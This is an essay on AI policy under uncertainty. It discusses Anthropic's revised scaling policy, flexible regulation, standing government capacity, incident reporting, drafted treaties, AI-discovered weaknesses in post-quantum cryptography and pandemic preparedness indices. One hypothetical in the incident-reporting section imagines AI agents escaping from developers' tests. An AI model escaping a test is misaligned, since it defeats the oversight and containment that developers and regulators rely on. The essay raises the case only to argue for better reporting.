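1. The thresholds were hard to read. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
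2. Governments had not followed. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade them to act, but American politics had turned towards competition and growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The announcement cites a RAND report which found that the strongest standard of security for AI models was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same argument to Time.

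The company's defenders say the old pledge also distorted its judgment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that finding a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very expensive pause, which gave the company a reason not to make that finding. Triggers generally have this weakness, because the more drastic the required action, the more pressure there is on whoever decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

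Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, and it will then wait until it can contain the risk as well as they have. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which the company thinks is likely enough to prepare for.

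Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with public safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It kept the safeguards it already had.

Some readers suspected another motive because the change came during a dispute with the US Defense Department that put a $200 million contract at risk. An unnamed source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the change was unrelated to the dispute. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year earlier, which supports the source's account.

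Few of the critics argue that Anthropic should have paused just because it had promised to. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks it was better to drop the pledge openly than to break it quietly later, but he objects that people had relied on it. When someone complained that the first policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He calls the old policy unworkable but also wants the company held to account for promising it. Mowshowitz concludes that people will now give less weight to safety promises from any AI company.

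Anthropic's defenders reply that the pledge was never absolute. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader, covering any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that the pledge was therefore always conditional, but add that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and didn't correct that impression. The critics have the stronger argument here, because the exception was in a footnote and a promise influences other people through what they understand it to mean.

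Karnofsky also denies that the company can rewrite its policy at will, because this revision took a long and difficult year. Later revisions came faster. The changelog in a newer edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July 2026. The number of versions doesn't show whether they loosened anything, but it suggests the process is no longer slow enough to count as a safeguard.

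The trigger that worked required an action the company could afford and carry out alone. Pausing would have cost the company far more, and the company also controlled the text. By contrast, when the EPA ignored its five-year deadline, opponents could sue, and the EPA could not delete the deadline.

### The price of flexibility

Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a double-edged sword. They make it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote them predicted the future well enough, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. The value of flexibility therefore depends on how often surprises make a rule wrong.

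Suppose an outdated rule does a country 10 units of harm a year. Parliament takes three years to correct a fixed rule, which allows 30 units of harm, while officials can correct a flexible one in six months, which allows 5. Flexibility prevents 25 units of harm each time a surprise makes a rule outdated. That averages 2.5 units a year if such surprises happen once a decade, and 10 if they happen four times a decade. The figures are invented, but a real government could make the same calculation and compare the result with the yearly drawbacks of flexibility.

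One drawback of flexible rules is repeated lobbying. A company that dislikes a fixed rule fights it once in parliament and perhaps once in court, but it can fight a flexible rule at every review. McCray and colleagues suggest that campaign groups may dislike planned adaptation because they have less money than companies to argue the same case repeatedly.

Officials can also loosen a flexible rule as easily as they can tighten it. The Commission could raise the 10²⁵ threshold until the rule covered almost nobody, if the Parliament and the national governments let it. Lawmakers can try to prevent this by making a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. American law on drinking water, for example, requires the EPA to review its standards every six years and forbids it to weaken them. But if a feared danger turns out to be small, a rule that can't be loosened stays too strict, and lawmakers who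 know this may choose a weaker rule at the start.

Companies also need to know what they will have to do. A business that spent heavily to be ready for the AI Act's high-risk duties in August 2026 gained little over one that waited, and more businesses may wait next time. When the Commission proposed delaying the duties, it first suggested that they begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. This was sensible because companies can't follow standards that don't exist, but nobody could have known the date in advance. The final law set fixed dates, which companies can plan for even if the standards are late again.

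A rule can still provide some certainty if only part of it is adjustable. Producers of CFCs didn't know in 1987 how strict the limits would become, but they knew which chemicals the Montreal Protocol covered, who could change the limits, and that they would get at least six months' notice. An AI law could similarly fix the duty to test models and the notice period, and leave the threshold and the list of tests open to change.

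Lawmakers would still have to decide who makes the changes. A developer knows most about its own models but pays for any stricter rule, so it shouldn't be the only one who can rewrite it. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it may learn about a new danger months after the developer does, unless the law gives it the staff and access to find out sooner.

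## Institutions and measures kept ready for any surprise

A government's standing capacity includes the staff and access that a regulator needs to spot new dangers, as well as the powers, information channels and drafted measures that the government keeps ready without knowing what it will use them for. A fire brigade is a familiar example, because its crews also deal with floods, car crashes and chemical leaks.

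### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. A city that anticipates floods builds a wall, while a resilient city keeps savings, rescue crews and spare housing, which would also help after an earthquake.

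Wildavsky thought governments relied too much on anticipation. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so a government that tries to prevent them all spends most of its money on false alarms and has less left for the danger it missed.

Suppose a government can afford to prevent 20 of 100 imaginable dangers, all equally harmful, and two of the 100 will happen. If it picks its 20 at random, it will prevent 0.4 of the two on average. If it spends the same money on reserves that halve the harm from any danger, it avoids the equivalent of one whole danger. Prevention would do better only if each of the two had more than a 50% chance of being among the 20. The reserves would also help with a danger that wasn't among the 100.

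Wildavsky recommended anticipation when officials can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. A hospital that vaccinates its nurses before flu season meets both conditions. If only one condition is met, he recommended relying mostly on resilience, and if neither is met, on resilience alone.

Much of AI policy fails the first condition, but some meets both. By early 2026, for example, officials could expect AI to get better at finding software flaws, and they knew the remedy was to fix them faster.

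### Harms that cannot be undone

Resilience works only if enough survives the damage for people to recover and learn. Wildavsky quotes an opponent, the political theorist Robert Goodin, who accepted trial and error only where people have good reason to expect errors to be small and can soon recognise and correct them. Goodin was writing about nuclear power, which he thought failed this test.

A danger with a 1% chance each year of destroying a country has about a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Nobody would be left to learn from the disaster and make the next one less likely, as people would after an ordinary disaster. Officials could also infer very little from 49 quiet years about the risk in the fiftieth.

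Smaller harms can be permanent too. If a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer can't take the copy back. Trying to anticipate harms like this may be worthwhile even when officials predict badly.

Wildavsky's supporters can reply that prevention also causes irreversible harm, as when patients die because a ban delayed a medicine. This is a good argument against trying to prevent every conceivable irreversible harm, but it is much weaker when someone has described how the harm would happen and the precaution would burden people little. A government can also prepare to prevent a harm without restricting anyone yet.

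### Winter and Bullock's proposal

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a detailed case for this kind of preparation. They want democratic governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and to build the ability to regulate it well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
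2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what dangers it will bring or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

They do not defend the first assumption. For the third, they point out that someone can think governments overregulated nuclear power stations and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons.

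| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Information | Confidential reports to a federal agency, published safety plans, and later audits |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Testing | Permanent legal status and more money for the Commerce Department's testing centre |
| Staff | Higher pay, faster hiring and a reserve of private experts for emergencies |
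| Security | Voluntary standards against theft, which federal contracts could require |
| Legal authority | Rules that start when a trigger occurs, and definitions that an agency can update |
| State laws | No federal override until Congress has decided what should replace them |

The whistleblower proposal would fill a gap in American law. Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview without warning. An employee who reported the danger might have had no protection, because most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to manage those risks.

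Their case for updatable definitions resembles the one for the AI Act's adjustable threshold. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and a few months later DeepSeek released R1, which apparently cost far less. But lowering the cost limit alone would not have covered R1, because the bill was also limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek's model needed.

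Winter and Bullock say these measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. They acknowledge that audits would be more of a burden. Their claim also holds only while the government is preparing. Once a trigger puts a strict rule into force, companies will pay for it, and investors may take that into account years earlier.

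The proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend almost without limit, on the grounds that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the benefit. A programme that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $20 billion. A good testing centre might be worth that much, but slightly better paperwork in one agency would not.

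The main shortage may be of specialists rather than money, since regulators, auditors and developers compete for the same people. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock still count Britain among the governments that struggle to spend enough on expertise.

### Objections from both sides

Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) draws on Wildavsky's case for resilience to argue that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Winter and Bullock reply that this view usually relies on doubts about how powerful AI will become, and they use nuclear weapons to show where it fails. But Thierer makes an exception when someone has a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, so nuclear weapons don't refute him.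 The two sides would still disagree about who can recognise a compelling case in time, and a government without its own testers would have to rely on what the developer tells it.

Supporters of Thierer have a better argument against standing capacity itself, which is that an agency with inspectors and legal powers will look for ways to use them. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule out abuse, but answer that testing and reporting are hard to misuse. They deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They accuse the Defense Department of using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

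Other critics want strict rules now, such as a ban or a licence for every advanced model. Winter and Bullock object that governments predict technology badly and then find their rules hard to change. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. They add that a ban has no chance of passing soon, so its supporters should back these measures in the meantime. This is partly persuasive, because inspectors and reports would also help to enforce a strict rule, but it does not answer the worry that the harm may come before the government acts.

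Suppose strict rules would cost 10 units and prevent a catastrophe that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost 200. A government with standing capacity could wait and still prevent the catastrophe, but only if a clear warning came first. Leaving aside the cost of the capacity and of any rules imposed after a warning, an 80% chance of a warning makes the expected loss from waiting 0.1 × 0.2 × 200, or 4, so waiting is better. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.7 × 200, or 14, and strict rules are better. The break-even point is 50%. Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about waiting, because they disagree about how likely a warning is.

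### Reporting incidents

Governments get more warning if companies report accidents and near misses. Suppose five developers each have an AI agent escape from a test in the same year, without much harm. Each developer can dismiss its own case as a fluke, but an office that receives all five reports can ask whether the escapes had the same cause.

Winter and Bullock explain that outside researchers can check a company's public reports, while confidential reports to an agency can include trade secrets and security details that the company couldn't safely publish. They think federal agencies should collect the confidential reports because most states can't store or analyse them securely.

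A reporting rule can miss surprises if it defines incidents too narrowly. SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California. Its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that only exposed a company's data might not count. A broader rule could cover any event in which a model went beyond the limits its operators had set, but it would also produce many trivial reports, and the agency would need enough staff to read them.

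The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), covers research that Anthropic disclosed that July. The monitor relies on news reports, so it can't include incidents that companies keep secret.

Companies are also less likely to report themselves if they expect a penalty. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. The task force's November recommendation on liability relief follows similar reasoning. An AI scheme would need similar exclusions, or a company could escape punishment for gross carelessness by reporting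 it.

### Drafted treaties and crisis mandates

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare international measures too. They think binding global rules for AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first. A crisis could open a policy window, and they recommend having several things ready for it:

- Treaties drafted in sections that negotiators can combine to suit the crisis
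- AI safety institutes with a formal role in emergencies, and the money to perform it
- Emergency powers that start at a defined trigger and remain subject to the courts
- Direct lines between governments and between their technical experts
- Ways to shut down a dangerous system quickly
- Joint investigations into what caused an incident

Their example of a drafted treaty is the 2016 amendment limiting hydrofluorocarbons. The American-led draft was complete years before governments agreed to it. A draft like this saves time once governments want an agreement, but it doesn't give them a reason to seek one.

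The recommendations are based partly on three past crises. One was the WannaCry attack, in which a program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and the attackers demanded payment. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

| Crisis | What already existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and a forum for financial regulators | Emergency loans, stricter bank rules and a stronger international board |
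| WannaCry, 2017 | A new British cybersecurity centre and informal contacts between experts | Central handling of cyberattacks in Britain, but little international change |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | A World Health Organization unable to enforce its advice | Mostly separate national responses |

The financial crisis supports the recommendations best. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials broadly understood how the failures spread, and central banks could lend immediately. One of the later reforms includes a trigger that requires a bank to hold more capital and accept closer supervision once its importance score passes a set level. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, so preparation also affects who writes them.

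The WannaCry attack is a less convincing example. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the British centre with coordinating the response, but an independent researcher stopped the attack by registering a web address. Many hospitals had not installed a patch that Microsoft released two months earlier, and routine updates would have helped them more than any crisis plan.

COVID-19 shows that an existing institution is not enough. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the World Health Organization's weak powers, public distrust of experts, and the national rivalries that later slowed the pandemic agreement. Three cases can't show which of these mattered most, because nearly all the conditions favoured the response to the financial crisis and almost none favoured the response to COVID-19.

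### The encryption warning of December 2026

A measure a government prepares for one danger can sometimes also help against another. Secure internet connections usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key while others are listening. The common RSA method relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly, though nobody has built one.

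Governments started preparing for quantum computers that could break encryption long before AI became a serious codebreaker. The move to quantum-resistant methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, has been under way since about 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. By September 2022, the NSA had set a 2035 deadline for the move, according to OODA Loop's *NSA sets 2035 post-quantum cryptography deadline; Joint Advisories with CISA and FBI* (2022). In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two of the main replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

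On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move at once. The agencies did not reveal which methods were affected (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026), so outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are.

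The warning changed the pace but did not reverse the policy, because the main deadlines stayed the same. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes a June memo that requires agencies to protect key agreement in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035.

The quantum plan was useful against AI because most of the work of replacing a cryptographic method is the same whatever breaks it. An agency has to find every place where it uses the method, decide which systems matter most, and buy equipment that can run a replacement. NIST had taken about eight years to choose and publish its first standards. Without the quantum programme, agencies would have been starting their replacement work in December 2026.

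In February 2023, someone on a NIST forum had raised the possibility of an AI threat. Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, replied sceptically that ChatGPT played chess poorly, and that even a future AI wouldn't find a faster solution to a problem if none existed. So someone had already thought of the threat, but the quantum plan would have helped even if no one had.

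The pace of changing encryption methods matters because spies are already copying encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Changing the method afterwards doesn't protect those copies, so the loss can't be undone.

For example, an agency's records may have to stay secret for ten years, and its move to the new encryption method may take eight. The last records encrypted under the old method then stop being sensitive in year 18, so a break of that method in year 20 exposes nothing important. If AI brings the break forward to year 15, everything the agency encrypted between years 5 and 8 is exposed. Finishing the move in five years would have prevented this.

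### A possible weakness in the replacement

Two days before the warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum attack on some of the underlying problems, and the attack beats earlier methods when the keys are large enough. Matishak and Martin say it is unclear whether the agencies had this research in mind, and the NSA continued to recommend the lattice standards.

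An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(*n*/2 + 1000). For a key of size 1,000, the old attack takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁵⁰⁰. The new attack is faster only for keys larger than 2,000. The attack reported in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) is similarly impractical at the key sizes people use. Researchers quoted in the article said it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

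The result still matters because it weakens an assumption behind the standards. Both standards use lattices with extra structure for efficiency. ML-KEM's designers estimated its strength as if the structure gave attackers no advantage, because the best known attacks didn't use it. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had quoted that reasoning critically in June. The estimate still seems sound for real keys, but Anthropic said the new attack had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

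AI had already done more damage to a less established method. In July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had improved the best known attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering, and had effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours to find the improvement, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years.

If AI can also weaken the cryptographic methods meant to resist quantum computers, the most durable part of the quantum programme is the ability to replace a method quickly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, recommended that organisations design systems for quick replacement and continue moving to the new methods. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, explained in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that stopping would leave them with RSA and similar methods, which need far fewer quantum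 resources to break.

The group also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. One discovery could break two methods based on the same kind of lattice, but two unrelated methods are unlikely to both fail, like two independent arguments about a risk. NIST partly prepared for such a discovery in 2025 by choosing HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup to ML-KEM. The group now wants NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, even if they are less efficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

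This flexibility costs money, especially for hardware that is hard to update. The NSA asked operators to make sure their systems have enough memory and processing power for future methods, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Operators may therefore pay for capacity they never use.

The agencies and companies were less prepared to explain the research to the public. A cryptic link had started days of rumours that AI had broken the encryption used by banks and messaging apps. The Block reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left outsiders to reassure people. The review group appeared only that weekend. Many of its members had attended a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two weeks earlier. That probably helped them organise so fast, but another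 discovery might not come so soon after a workshop.

### The countries that looked best prepared for COVID-19

The strongest evidence against relying on standing capacity comes from public health. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their laboratories, emergency plans, health systems and other preparations for epidemics.

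In the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their preparedness for epidemics, the United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54. By the end of 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 2,000 people per million in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and about 10 per million in New Zealand.

*Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher preparedness scores had recorded more cases and deaths. A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 covered 177 countries and adjusted for factors such as age. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other. The researchers estimated that raising trust between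 people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of infections, if trust was the cause.

Defenders of the index say that raw death counts make rich countries look worse. Suppose COVID-19 kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of younger ones. A country where 20% of the infected are over 65 will lose 1,080 of every 100,000 people infected, while one where 5% are over 65 will lose 345, even with identical care. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations and to leave more deaths unrecorded. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths and found that higher-scoring countries did better on average.

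That finding counters the claim that preparation made things worse, and may mean that capacity helped. It doesn't explain the American result, since the United States did badly even compared with other rich countries. The index's creators say they measured which tools a country had, not whether its leaders would use them. They had also given the United States the lowest possible mark for public confidence in government. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that a country can have excellent tools and still fail.

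An AI readiness score that counted testers, drafted laws and emergency plans would have the same weakness, and it could quickly go out of date. In November 2025, CISA's acting director told staff that about 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Thirteen months later, CISA was one of the three agencies behind the encryption warning. A government could learn more from an unannounced drill, which would test whether the posts are filled and whether anyone senior acts on staff reports.
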